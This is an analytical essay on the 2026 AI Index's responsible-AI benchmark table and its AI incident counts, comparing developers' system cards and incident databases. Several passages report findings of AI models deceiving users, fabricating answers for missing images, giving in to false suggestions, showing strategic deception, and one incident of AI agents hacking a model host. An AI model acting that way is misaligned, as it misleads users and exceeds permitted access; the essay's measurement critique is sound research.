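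The editors want developers to publish these results so that people can compare models. Seven models make 21 pairs, so nine tests would allow 189 comparisons between two models on the same test if every result were reported. Stanford HAI notes that only GPT-5.2 has a StrongREJECT result. The other reported results are three for Claude Opus 4.5, each on a different test, and one for Mistral Large 3. Only the Mistral result could share a test with one of Claude's, so the developers' own results allow at most one of the 189 comparisons. The 36 capability results allow at least 54 comparisons, however they are spread across the tests.

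That difference is so large that small errors in the table wouldn't remove it. An outsider in 2026 could make almost no comparisons on these nine tests using the developers' published results.

### Where the twelve missing marks went

The number of RAI marks fell by 12 between the two editions. It breaks down like this:

- The editors included one OpenAI model instead of two, which removed 6 marks.
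- OpenAI's remaining model had 1 mark, where each of its predecessors had 6, a loss of 5.
- Google and DeepSeek each lost their only mark.
- Mistral AI joined the table and added 1.

Anthropic had three marks in both years, and Meta and xAI had none in either.

So half of the fall comes from the choice of models rather than any change in developers' behaviour. A fairer comparison counts one model for each of the six developers that appear in both editions. On that basis, the RAI share fell from 11 of 54 (20%) to 4 of 54 (7%). The drop is still steep, but OpenAI accounts for five of the seven lost marks. The other five developers together went from 5 of 45 to 3 of 45.

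Two marks are too few to support a claim about the industry. The table's 63 cells are closer to a sample of seven documents than to 63 separate decisions. A developer usually decides what to publish one document at a time, so the cells in a column tend to be filled or left empty together.

### Did the list favour OpenAI?

The GPT-4.5 card contains results on six of the nine tests: BBQ, Toxic WildChat, StrongREJECT, WMDP, MakeMePay and MakeMeSay. This matches the model's six marks. The card also gives o1's scores on the first four, and o1 had six marks too.

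OpenAI created several of the nine tests, including SimpleQA, MakeMePay and MakeMeSay. It also made the Toxic WildChat test in the GPT-4.5 card, using WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations. For each category of harm, OpenAI selected the 200 conversations whose last user message got the highest score from its moderation software. Another developer could fill that row only by copying OpenAI's selection or making a similar one.

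Half of GPT-4.5's marks were therefore for tests that OpenAI designed or assembled itself. Competitors, unsurprisingly, hadn't published results on them, and it is a stretch to treat the missing results as failures to use a shared standard.

None of this proves that the editors took their list from OpenAI's system cards. HarmBench and Cybench are on the list but not in the GPT-4.5 card. OpenAI also published results on BBQ, StrongREJECT and WMDP, which outside researchers created, so it deserves credit for some openness. OpenAI probably published more than its rivals in early 2025, and the list probably exaggerated its lead.

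Because the list follows one company's habits so closely, the table will also change a lot when that company changes them. OpenAI was already reconsidering how to test persuasion when it released GPT-4.5, and its persuasion tests included MakeMePay and MakeMeSay. In the next table, GPT-5.2 had a mark only for StrongREJECT. It had none for the other five benchmarks marked for GPT-4.5, including MakeMePay and MakeMeSay.

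### One list renewed, the other frozen

Capability benchmarks quickly become too easy. Once every leading model gets nearly full marks on one, developers stop reporting it and move to a harder one. In 2026, the AI Index Report changed its list of capability benchmarks to match, but left its RAI list unchanged.

Safety tests can also become outdated. Anthropic used to check whether its models refused WildChat prompts labelled "toxic". The *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* explained that this no longer captured good behaviour. A model can sometimes give a safe and useful answer to a request that looks harmful, and the old scoring would penalise it for doing so. Anthropic built its own grading scheme instead. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is in the 2025 table, so one of the nine tests was already out of date for one of the seven models when the list first appeared.

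The fixed list also leaves out results on newer problems. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) includes a section on whether the model avoids accidentally destroying data, a risk that matters much more now that models act on people's computers. If a developer replaced an old test with a new one like this, it would get fewer marks even though it had published just as much.

A smaller difference is that a developer could fill the first capability row with any of three versions of MMLU, and the second with either of two versions of GPQA, whereas each RAI row lists only one test.

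All of this lowers the RAI share over time, but how much is unclear because the table doesn't show what developers published in place of the nine tests. The editors could find out fairly easily by borrowing a method from price statistics. When people stop buying something in the basket of goods used to track prices, one way statisticians handle this is to price the old and new baskets over the same period. The AI Index could similarly check the same seven models against the old list of safety tests and an updated one. If the table for the updated list were nearly as empty, that would be good evidence that developers are publishing fewer comparable safety results.

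Updating the list can also skew the comparison. If the editors pick capability benchmarks because most developers already report them, the capability table will be fairly full because of how the benchmarks were chosen. The editors don't say whether they do this, but it looks that way from the lists. A fair test of the basic finding would take the nine safety benchmarks that the most developers report and check how full that table is. The closest evidence is in the 2024 edition, where only three of the five developers reported the most common RAI benchmark.

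### A rising headline over a falling count

The AI Index's headlines about this subject have become milder as the share of filled RAI cells has fallen.

| Edition | RAI cells filled | Wording of the headline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 36% | Standardised evaluations are "seriously lacking" |
| 2025 | 27% | Evaluation is "still uncommon", but new benchmarks are emerging |
| 2026 | 8% | RAI benchmarking "is increasing", but not keeping up with AI advances |

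The text under the 2026 headline says that reporting on RAI benchmarks "remains sparse". Stanford HAI can hold both views if "benchmarking" means people creating more tests and outside groups running them. The chapter's overview mentions an expansion in new safety benchmarks, and the text under the 2025 headline named two, HELM Safety and AIR-Bench, neither of which is in the reporting table.

Still, most people who read only the headline would conclude that developers are doing better. The table is the chapter's direct measure of what developers report, and it has 5 marks, down 71% from 17 the year before. The accompanying text describes a gap that "persists" but never compares the two counts. Perhaps the editors knew that their own choices partly caused the fall and decided not to emphasize it. If so, they should have told readers, because anyone with both editions can count the marks and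 draw the wrong conclusion.

### What a mark leaves out

A mark doesn't show whether the published result was good. In the 2025 table, o1 and GPT-4.5 each have six RAI marks, but their scores on the same test can be far apart. For StrongREJECT, OpenAI measured how safely each model responded to the 10% of jailbreaks that worked best for each harmful request, with 1 as the best possible score. The score was 0.87 for o1 and 0.34 for GPT-4.5.

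GPT-4.5 also got a payment out of its target in 57% of MakeMePay games, more often than any other model in OpenAI's comparison, and won 72% of its MakeMeSay games. So a model that coped badly with strong jailbreaks and was OpenAI's best at these two kinds of manipulation has one of the two fullest columns in the 2025 table. OpenAI was right to publish those numbers, but six marks in the table are not a sign that a model is safe.

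Some marks also cover less than they seem to. OpenAI tested GPT-4.5 on the 1,520 biology questions in WMDP, about two fifths of the full set. The model's score barely changed, from 83% before OpenAI applied its safety measures to 85% afterwards, presumably because the model was still willing to answer multiple-choice questions. On OpenAI's longer questions about making biological weapons, the same measures cut the score to zero at every stage because the model refused to answer. The WMDP score measures what GPT-4.5 knew, so it doesn't reflect this change in what the model would tell people.

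Two marks in the same row may not represent comparable results. In MakeMePay, which tests whether a model can con another model into giving it money, the result depends on which model plays the target (OpenAI used GPT-4o) and on whether testers measure how often the model is paid or how much it gets in total. GPT-4.5 was paid most often, partly because it asked for only two or three dollars, but OpenAI's deep research system got more money in total.

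Tests of refusal have a similar weakness. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) cites earlier findings that seemingly minor choices, such as the judge model and the wording of its instructions, can substantially change a safety score. The paper examines five benchmarks, including StrongREJECT, on 13 open-source models to separate the effect of the questions from that of the scoring. If two developers used different judges, the gap between their StrongREJECT scores could come from the judges as well as the models. The table would be more useful if each cell gave the score, the version of the test and the judge.

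## What an empty cell in the table means

An empty cell in the AI Index's reporting table should mean that the developer published no result on that test, but this isn't true for xAI's Grok 4.1. The model has no marks in either table, yet xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) contains results on WMDP, Cybench and MakeMeSay, three of the nine responsible AI benchmarks. The results are on page 4 of the six-page card, which is dated November 17, 2025, months before the 2026 edition of the Index came out.

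Grok 4.1 has results on three of the benchmarks in the responsible AI table. It answered 87% of WMDP's biology questions correctly and 84% of both its chemistry and cybersecurity questions, solved 39% of the Cybench puzzles, and won none of its MakeMeSay games. Marking all three results would tie it with Claude Opus 4.5 for the most marks in the table. Stanford HAI is therefore wrong to say that only Claude Opus 4.5 has results on more than two of these benchmarks.

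The empty capability column does match the card, which has no results on any of the nine capability benchmarks. In the card, xAI published safety results on shared tests but left out the usual scores for mathematics, coding and general knowledge, which is the opposite of what the AI Index generally found.

### The other six models

Gemini 3's column is also empty, though it should arguably have at least one mark. Google DeepMind's web page for the model lists a score of 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro on SimpleQA Verified, an updated version of SimpleQA. A strict count might exclude variants, but the editors seem to have accepted this one from Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.5 has three marks, and the three matching tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for that model are BBQ, Cybench and SimpleQA Verified.

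The editors also seem to have accepted a variant benchmark from Google on the capability side. Gemini 3 has eight capability marks, but Google's page has results on eight of the nine capability benchmarks only if MMMU-Pro counts as MMMU. If the editors worked from that page, they gave Google a mark for MMMU-Pro but none for SimpleQA Verified, which is a few rows further down.

GPT-5.2's only mark in the table is for StrongREJECT. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a StrongREJECT score of 0.975 for GPT-5.2 Thinking, but the score comes from OpenAI's adaptation of the benchmark, which uses the company's own set of disallowed requests. OpenAI also removed the examples that all its models, including older ones, had consistently handled safely. The score is therefore not comparable with other companies' StrongREJECT scores or with those OpenAI published for o1 and GPT-4.5.

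Mistral Large 3's mark is for SimpleQA. NVIDIA's reference page for users of the model, *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*, repeats Mistral's score of 23.79%.

| Model | Marks in the AI Index | Results in the developer's documents | Page |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 1 | StrongREJECT (adapted and filtered) | 4–5 |
| Gemini 3 | 0 | SimpleQA Verified | Web page |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | WMDP, Cybench, MakeMeSay | 4 |
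| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | BBQ, SimpleQA Verified, Cybench | 46–47, 48–50, 150–151 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 1 | SimpleQA | Web page |

The count of one result for Google is a minimum. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), a separate document about severe risks, has a chart of three outside benchmarks in biology and chemistry, but its text names only two. Neither is on the AI Index's list, though the third could be.

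The empty columns for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick are easier to believe. The conclusion of *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists the model's limitations as narrower world knowledge, the length of its answers and weakness on complex tasks, and doesn't list safety. Meta leads its list of Llama 4 results with tests of reading images, charts and documents. Meta did some safety testing, and ConductAtlas' *Provision record* quotes the Llama 4 model card on recurring red teaming, with extra attention to weapons, child safety and cyberattacks. But the quoted passage gives no score, so it would not count for a mark under any rule.

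If those two columns are right, the seven developers published 9 of the 63 possible results (14%), while the AI Index counts 5 (8%). A stricter count that excludes SimpleQA Verified and OpenAI's adapted StrongREJECT gives 6 (10%). On either count, the AI Index's basic finding still holds, because this table is much less filled than the capability table, which is 57% full.

The trend is less certain. For the six developers in both editions, counting one model each, the share of filled cells appeared to fall from 20% to 7%. With the corrections, it falls from 20% to 15%, and all of the decline comes from OpenAI. The number of results for the other five developers rose from 5 to 7. The 2025 table may have similar omissions, so even this smaller fall is uncertain.

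### What two nearly empty columns leave out

GPT-5.2 has one mark in the table, but OpenAI's card for it has 26 pages, nearly all about safety tests or dangerous capabilities. OpenAI scored the model on difficult conversations in eleven categories of harm, including self-harm, extremism and emotional reliance on the chatbot. To test for bias, it used over 600 prompts in which the user gave a name more common among men or among women, and a grader checked whether differences between the answers reflected harmful stereotypes. OpenAI also had the model attempt nine simulated attacks on computer networks, and it completed six.

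The most informative part is about deception, which OpenAI defines as a mismatch between what the model tells the user and what it reasoned or did. In samples of real ChatGPT traffic, GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive 1.6% of the time, down from 7.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking. But it did worse when OpenAI asked questions about images, removed the images, and demanded answers in a strict format, such as a single whole number. It answered anyway 88.8% of the time, compared with 34.3% for its predecessor. OpenAI says the model put following the format ahead of admitting it had no image. Someone deciding whether to let this model process scanned invoices would want to know that, but couldn't learn it from the table, whether the cells for the nine tests were marked or empty.

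Gemini 3 has no marks in the table, yet Google DeepMind tested whether the model could change people's minds in an experiment with 610 people in Britain. Some participants talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them, while a control group read flashcards with common arguments. The researchers measured how participants' opinions shifted and whether they would sign a petition or donate to a cause. Gemini 3 Pro was more effective than the flashcards on most measures, but not significantly more effective than Gemini 2.5 Pro. This experiment is much closer to the real danger than MakeMePay, which involves no people.

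Google's hacking tests also went beyond the AI Index's list. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, and passed Google's early-warning threshold. Google then tried 13 new challenges that simulate attacks from start to finish, and the model completed none. Outside testers also found a "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google's experts judged this very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model was still poor at hiding what it was doing.

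Stanford HAI accepts that an empty table doesn't necessarily mean developers are ignoring responsible AI, since they also do internal evaluations, red teaming and alignment testing. But "internal" understates how much the developers disclosed. OpenAI and Google published these results, so anyone can read them, though outsiders mostly can't compare them.

### Why the results don't line up

In 2024, Reuel described a mismatch between developers' tests, and deception is a good example of it. Four of the seven developers published something about deception, and each used a different measure.

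| Developer | What it measured | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | How often a monitor finds deception in real ChatGPT traffic | 1.6% for GPT-5.2 Thinking |
| xAI | How often the model contradicts its own beliefs when pressed to lie, over 1,000 questions | 49% for Grok 4.1 Thinking |
| Anthropic | How often the model goes along with a false premise that it rejects when asked directly | Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate of the models compared |
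| Google DeepMind | Whether the model deceives in outside testers' scenarios where it can gain by doing so | Substantial propensity in limited circumstances |

Grok 4.1's deception figure is about thirty times GPT-5.2's, but the two figures measure very different things and can't be used to compare the models. OpenAI's figure includes ordinary requests, where a model has little reason to deceive anyone. Every question in xAI's test, MASK, pressures the model to lie. We can't tell from these documents whether GPT-5.2 would do better or worse than Grok 4.1 on MASK.

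Some developers publish only the change from their previous model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists a result of −10.4% on its main automated test of text safety, meaning 10.4 percentage points fewer violations than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The card doesn't show whether the rate fell, for example, from 12% to under 2% or from 50% to about 40%. Google adds that the results are not directly comparable with those in its earlier cards because it has improved the tests.

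Scores may not be comparable even when companies use the same set of questions. ProtocolQA, part of a public biology benchmark called LAB-Bench, asks what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. xAI used the multiple-choice version, and Grok 4.1 scored 79%, the same as human experts. OpenAI turned 108 of the questions into short-answer ones, and all its models scored below the median expert, who got 42%. Most of the gap between Grok 4.1 and OpenAI models such as GPT-5.2 could come from the format rather than from knowledge of laboratory work, because a model can eliminate wrong options only in the multiple-choice version.

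The number of attempts matters even more in tests of hacking. Google counted a challenge as solved if Gemini 3 Pro succeeded at least once in 75 attempts. OpenAI's main hacking measure allows 12 attempts. On Cybench, Anthropic reported the average success rate for a single attempt. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a challenge each time, and the attempts are independent. Its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − 0.95^*k*:

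| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% |
| 12 | 46% |
| 75 | 98% |

The same model would score very badly under one rule and almost perfectly under another. Neither rule is wrong, because they matter to different attackers. An attacker who can try again without penalty cares about the last row, while one who will get caught after a single failure cares about the first. Google DeepMind also gave Gemini 3 Pro more tools and longer runs than its earlier models, and acknowledges that this prevents a strict comparison even among its own models.

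Developers also treat refusals differently. When a model refuses to answer a question about dangerous biology, a tester can count that as a wrong answer or try to find out what the model knows. xAI removed its safeguards before testing for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic tested some versions of Claude Opus 4.5 without safety training and based its assessment on the highest score from any version. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 Thinking scored lower than earlier models on one set of biology questions because it refused more often. Its score was below the experts' consensus mark of 80%, but would have been 83% if OpenAI had counted every refusal as a pass.

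With the table corrected, two of the nine tests allow a comparison between developers that used the same version. On Cybench, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 82% of the challenges and Grok 4.1 solved 39%. Anthropic left out one of the 40 challenges, and the companies may have given their models different tools, but a gap this wide probably reflects a real difference in ability. Google and Anthropic both published results for SimpleQA Verified, though Anthropic's are in a chart that separates wrong answers from admissions of uncertainty.

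MakeMeSay scores, like MakeMePay scores, depend on the target model. xAI used its own Grok-3-Mini as the target, so Grok 4.1's 0% could mean that Grok 4.1 is bad at manipulation or that Grok-3-Mini is hard to manipulate. xAI took the score as a sign that Grok 4.1 poses no risk from advanced persuasion, but a test against one target is weak evidence for that.

### Shared tests that are missing from the list

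The previous edition's list of safety benchmarks may understate how much developers agree on which tests to use. Several use the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions from SecureBio about troubleshooting virus experiments. Google and xAI name it in their documents, and OpenAI uses 350 virology questions from SecureBio with the same expert baseline of 22%. All three and Anthropic also use at least part of LAB-Bench.

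Adding these two benchmarks to the AI Index's table would therefore fill at least 7 of the 14 new cells, or 50%, close to the 57% for capability benchmarks. The two rows are weak evidence about safety reporting in general because they were chosen after seeing the answers, and counting OpenAI's rewritten questions as a match is generous. But they do show that four leading developers have partly converged on the same biology tests, which the table doesn't reflect.

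Like WMDP, both tests measure dangerous knowledge. Developers seem to have converged much more on tests of dangerous knowledge than on tests of behaviour, such as resisting jailbreaks or avoiding stereotypes. Most still use their own tests for behaviour, so the gap that the AI Index describes is probably most serious there.

### Why developers use their own tests

Stanford HAI's main explanation for the empty cells is that some parts of responsible AI depend on context. A fairness measure that suits a hiring tool may not suit a system that diagnoses patients. This is true, but it applies to only one of the nine tests, BBQ. Anthropic has published BBQ results for all its recent models, so a developer can still report a common test alongside more specific ones. The editors say that refusals and resistance to jailbreaks apply more uniformly across uses, so context can't explain the empty cells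 for those tests.

A better explanation for the tests of severe risks is that each company has written its own rules about when a model becomes too dangerous to release without more protection. The tests exist to answer the company's own question, and the questions differ:

- OpenAI asks whether a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.
- Google DeepMind asks whether it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional harm on a severe scale.
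- Anthropic, for its next threshold, asks whether a model could raise a second-tier state's biological weapons programme to the level of a first-tier one.

A multiple-choice test can't settle any of these, and a test that suits the novice would be too easy for the state programme. So it makes sense for companies to build different tests here. Separate tests make much less sense for bias, factual errors or jailbreaks, which involve no company-specific threshold and cause similar problems for users of every model.

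Leakage is another reason to keep tests private. Questions published online can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then memorize the answers. OpenAI built one of its biology tests from laboratory procedures that aren't available online, and has kept another test unpublished. But developers still report capability benchmarks, which leak as well. Private tests can also overlap with training data. OpenAI took its two tests of prompt injection (hidden instructions in an email or web page that try to hijack the model) from the same data it used for training. The faster version of GPT-5.2 scored 0.997 on one of them, up from 0.575 for its predecessor. OpenAI warns that these scores don't show how the model would handle new attacks.

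Developers can keep using a shared test after its public questions have been used in training if the test's organisers score models on questions they have held back. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.5 on the public questions, including the test questions, from ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles. It first published the model's scores on the public test set, then replaced them with scores from the organisers' own run on a semi-private set. An outside body could hold back safety questions in the same way.

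A percentage score on a public test reveals very little that could help someone misuse a model. Four developers already publish scores in biology, the most sensitive subject, and publishing a score for bias or factual accuracy carries no comparable danger. The risk of misuse is a good reason to withhold the details of an attack that works, or a model's answers about growing a virus. Anthropic evidently considers some of its capabilities report sensitive, because it planned to give government testers in Britain and the United States a lightly redacted version.

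The least flattering explanation is that companies avoid comparisons they might lose. Nobody can establish motives from published documents, but what companies do publish is suggestive. Google DeepMind published rivals' SimpleQA Verified scores next to its own when Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1%, GPT-5.1 34.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 29.3%. Anthropic compared Claude Opus 4.5 with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 on political even-handedness, using a test it had designed, and Opus 4.5 did as well as them or better. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of Meta's models, separates the results in the model card from marketing claims, which include a high score on a public leaderboard for an "experimental chat" version of Maverick.

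Companies do, however, publish some unfavourable results. OpenAI disclosed the 88.8% result on missing images. According to xAI, Grok 4.1 Thinking was dishonest more often than Grok 4 on MASK (49% against 43%) and gave in to a user's mistaken suggestion more often (19% against 7%). But these results compare a model with its own predecessor. A customer who reads them may wait for the next version, but has no particular reason to switch to a competitor. Companies seem much more willing to admit that a model got worse than to show that a rival's is better.

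The thresholds companies set explain much of the variety in their tests of severe risks. The variety in tests of everyday behaviour seems more likely to come from a mix of convenience, tests that have become too easy and companies' reluctance to be ranked.

### A larger study of social impacts

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing models and 183 evaluations that appeared after release, a much larger sample than the AI Index's seven models. They looked for evidence about effects on society, such as bias, environmental impact and the labour behind the training data, and also interviewed people who develop models.

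The study found that developers' own reporting was sparse and often superficial, and that it had declined over time for bias and environmental impact. Outside evaluators covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously. But only the developer knows where its training data came from or what a training run cost, and the interviews suggested that companies give such disclosures low priority unless customers or regulators want them.

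This evidence supports the AI Index's broad conclusion and doesn't depend on the nine tests. It is also about a different part of responsible AI. A company can publish a great deal on biological weapons and hacking, as OpenAI and Google do, while publishing less about bias than it used to.

### One common set of tests?

Stanford HAI argues for common tests by pointing to capability benchmarks. Most developers report the same few, so outsiders can compare models, check the results and follow progress over time. Anthropic similarly says it runs Cybench as a common benchmark for comparing its models with others, and it uses harder challenges of its own to judge the most serious risks. Other companies could also run one public test alongside their private ones with little extra effort.

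The main objection to a common safety test is that developers would train for it. If regulators or customers paid attention to one jailbreak test, every developer would have a reason to do so. OpenAI's prompt-injection scores show that a model trained on similar examples can score high without anyone knowing how it would handle an unfamiliar attack. Tests also become less useful over time. Google DeepMind retired several of its hacking tests because they added little information, and says it prioritizes measuring its newest models accurately over keeping results consistent over time. A company that had to keep running an old test for the AI Index's table would spend effort on a result it no longer learned from.

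Outsiders can run jailbreak tests on any model they have access to, so the public can get a score even if the developer doesn't report one. This is especially easy for models like Mistral Large 3, which anyone can download under an open licence (Mistral AI, *Introducing Mistral 3*, 2025). Outside testing also makes scores comparable, because one group uses the same judge and attempt limit for every model. But outsiders usually can't remove a closed model's safeguards to test its underlying knowledge, so those results have to come from the developer or from testers the developer gives special access.

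The strongest case is for a small common core of questions that an outside body keeps secret and replaces regularly, with fixed rules for attempts, judges and safeguards. Developers would still need their own tests for their own thresholds. The objections about training and ageing are good reasons to change the questions often, but they also apply to capability benchmarks, and nobody treats them as a reason to stop comparing mathematics scores.

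The cards published since the 2026 edition show little sign of such a core, though two examples are not much evidence. In its card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI still scores the model on its own categories of disallowed content and compares it with GPT-5.4 Thinking. It traced one low score, for hateful content, to requests to translate offensive text, which don't break its rules. In its July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judges the model's risks partly by comparing it with another of its own models, Claude Fable 5. These comparisons help track one company's models, but they don't help a customer choose between companies.

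## Counting AI incidents

The AI Index measures what happens once people use AI systems mainly by counting AI incidents, though its company survey also covers them. It reports 362 incidents for 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024, based on the AI Incident Database (AIID), which human editors maintain. A second source, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (2025), or AIM, uses software to collect incidents from the news. AIM recorded 435 incidents in January 2026, and its six-month average reached 326 a month.

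Recorded incidents are rising in both sources. The count can rise because AI systems cause more harm, people use them more, journalists and editors record more of the harm, or the definition of an incident widens. The published figures don't separate these causes, so they are weak evidence either way about whether AI systems are becoming more dangerous.

### How an event becomes an AIID entry

On April 9, 2026, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion with AI-generated legal errors in a bankruptcy case. The filing is now Incident 1558 in the AI Incident Database (AIID). *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) uses it as an example of how editors should record a case.

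In the AI Incident Database (AIID), a report is a source document such as a news article, a court filing or a regulator's notice. Anyone can submit one, and the database's *About* page encourages people to do so even if they aren't sure the event qualifies. An editor then checks whether the incident already has an entry. If it does, the editor adds the report to that entry, so a second newspaper's story or a later lawsuit doesn't add to the incident count. By 2024, AIID had over 750 incidents and 3,000 reports, or about four reports per incident, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024).

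For a new event, the editor checks that something specific happened, that an AI system played a part, and that the source describes harm or a near miss. The AI system played a part if the harm probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without it. The harm can be modest. A wrongly suspended account may qualify, but a service outage that only annoys people doesn't. An invented legal citation counts as an incident if it reaches a court, but normally not if a lawyer catches it in a private draft.

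If a robot moves dangerously and a worker cuts the power, the event counts as a near miss. If the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, the event usually doesn't count, because a built-in safeguard worked. Better safeguards can therefore lower the count, which is appropriate for a measure of harm.

The editor then writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, names the companies and the people or groups harmed where the sources allow it, and dates the entry. The AI Index charts entries by year, so the bankruptcy motion should add one to the 2026 count in next year's edition. No one has to establish that the allegation is true. Atherton and McGregor describe AIID as a record of "publicly documented allegations", which is why so many of its titles contain "reportedly" or "allegedly".

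The AI Incident Database relies on very few people. Its About page lists two incident editors, Daniel Atherton and Sean McGregor, and credits Atherton with 902 new incidents, compared with 93 for the next named contributor. The AI Index's main figure for harm therefore depends partly on how much Atherton has time to read.

### Which year an incident belongs to

Editors date an incident by when the harm occurred, not by when the article was published or when they added the incident. For an ongoing problem, they use the date of the first known harm. If they can't establish either date, they use the date of a lawsuit or investigation, then that of the first public report, and finally the publication date of their main source. The date can still be unclear, as in Paeth and colleagues' example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud,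 partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm became part of the process, or when the harm to the families ended.

Because each incident's date is the date of the harm, late additions change the totals for past years. The AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page shows that in September 2026 editors added the case of a Kansas police lieutenant from a news story published in October 2022. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents that editors added from May to July 2026. Only 91 of them are dated 2026, while 41 are from 2025, 12 are from 2020 to 2024, and four have no date.

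Stanford HAI almost certainly took its count before May, because its AIM chart stops at January. Adding the 41 late entries to its count of 362 gives at least 403 incidents for 2025, unless editors have since deleted or redated some. This total excludes any entries added in other months. According to TechRound, the news site Cybernews counted 346.

The count for 2023 also rose after it was first published. The 2024 edition of the AI Index reported 123 incidents for 2023. A year later, Stanford HAI called the 233 incidents of 2024 a 56.4% increase, which implies 149 for 2023 (233 ÷ 1.564), 21% more than first reported.

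| Year of the incidents | First figure in the AI Index | Later figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 123 | 149, implied by the 2025 edition |
| 2024 | 233 | 233, in the 2026 edition |
| 2025 | 362 | At least 403, with entries from May to July 2026 |

The unchanged figure for 2024 is odd, since editors had another year to add late cases. The most likely explanation is that the AI Index reused its old number. If the 2024 total had also grown by 21%, it would be about 282, and the rise to 362 would be 28% instead of 55%.

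This also affects how the growth rates compare. The 56.4% figure understates growth because it compares a first count for 2024 with a fuller count for 2023, taken a year after that year's first count. Comparing the two first counts, 123 and 233, gives 89%. The 55% for 2025 seems to compare two first counts. A more consistent comparison therefore shows growth slowing from 89% to 55%, rather than holding steady as the published rates of 56% and 55% suggest. Even this comparison assumes that editors work through their backlog at a constant speed, but they have recently sped up. They added 101 entries from August to October 2025, going by the numbers in an earlier roundup by Atherton (2025), and 148 from May to July 2026.

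### How AIM turns news into incidents

AIM's software works from Event Registry, a platform that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps that have followed since November 2024:

1. The software retrieves about 1,000 events a day with tags for AI-related concepts, such as facial recognition or self-driving cars.
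2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, removes events that seem unrelated to harm. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to harm but hasn't yet done so.
3. The models classify each article in the same way, and the event takes the most common label. If two of three articles describe a hazard, the event becomes a hazard.
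4. Another model, o3-mini, writes a title, a summary and details such as the type of harm, using three articles from different outlets.
5. The software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. If not, it becomes a new entry.

AIM gathers articles about an event for four days. The OECD warns that AIM is likely to treat later articles as a separate event. A crash that leads to a lawsuit in the spring and a verdict in the autumn could therefore count as three events, whereas AIID's editors would keep one entry.

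Some recent entries show how hard the grouping is. Two entries dated September 10 and 11, 2026 both describe Anthropic's disclosure that hostile groups, including one in Yemen, had misused its Claude models. AIM classed both as incidents. An entry from September 4 combines two separate events, a lawsuit over news articles and a breach in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AIID has a separate entry for the breach and dates it to July 11.

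### Why AIM's count is so much larger

At 326 incidents a month, AIM would record about 3,900 a year, nearly 11 times AIID's total for 2025. AIM probably records more mainly because its software can scan news in many languages every day, while AIID has two editors. Stanford HAI notes that AIID's coverage leans towards English-language media and prominent cases. Repeated coverage of the same event also adds to AIM's total.

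The definitions also differ, and each is broader in some respects. The OECD explicitly includes breaches of labour and intellectual property rights, and harm that an AI system leads to indirectly. AIID counts near misses as incidents, whereas the OECD treats harm that hasn't happened as a hazard.

The AI Index's chart sensibly leaves out AIM's hazards, which in September included a bank chief executive's warning about job cuts and a debate over whether AI could crash the price of Bitcoin. AIM's total of incidents and hazards grew from about 17,048 in mid-September 2026 to about 19,565 in early December, or roughly 33 new entries a day. That is about 1,000 a month, about three times the number in the AI Index's chart, which counts only incidents.

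The OECD used older machine-learning methods for AIM before November 2024, and it later began relabelling past events with the new ones. The AI Index's chart of AIM data runs from 2020 to January 2026, so it spans the change. Unless the OECD had finished relabelling by then, part of the rise could come from the change in method.

Stanford HAI keeps AIID as its primary source because of the database's "reliability and stable incident records". In the next footnote of the same chapter, it acknowledges that the yearly totals aren't stable, though the individual records may be.

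### Four reasons for a rising count

A simple formula helps to separate the causes:

recorded incidents = uses of AI × harmful events per use × share of those events that editors record

The definition of an incident determines which events count as harmful. Recorded incidents rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025, a factor of 1.55. If AI use doubled over that period and editors recorded harm in the same way, incidents per use would have fallen by 22% (1.55 ÷ 2 = 0.78). If use grew by only 50% but editors also recorded a 20% larger share of the harm, the risk per use would still have fallen by 14% (1.55 ÷ 1.5 ÷ 1.2 = 0.86).

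Nobody knows the real numbers, and a single figure for all use of AI might not mean much, because a mile in a robotaxi, a conversation with a chatbot and a fake video are different kinds of units.

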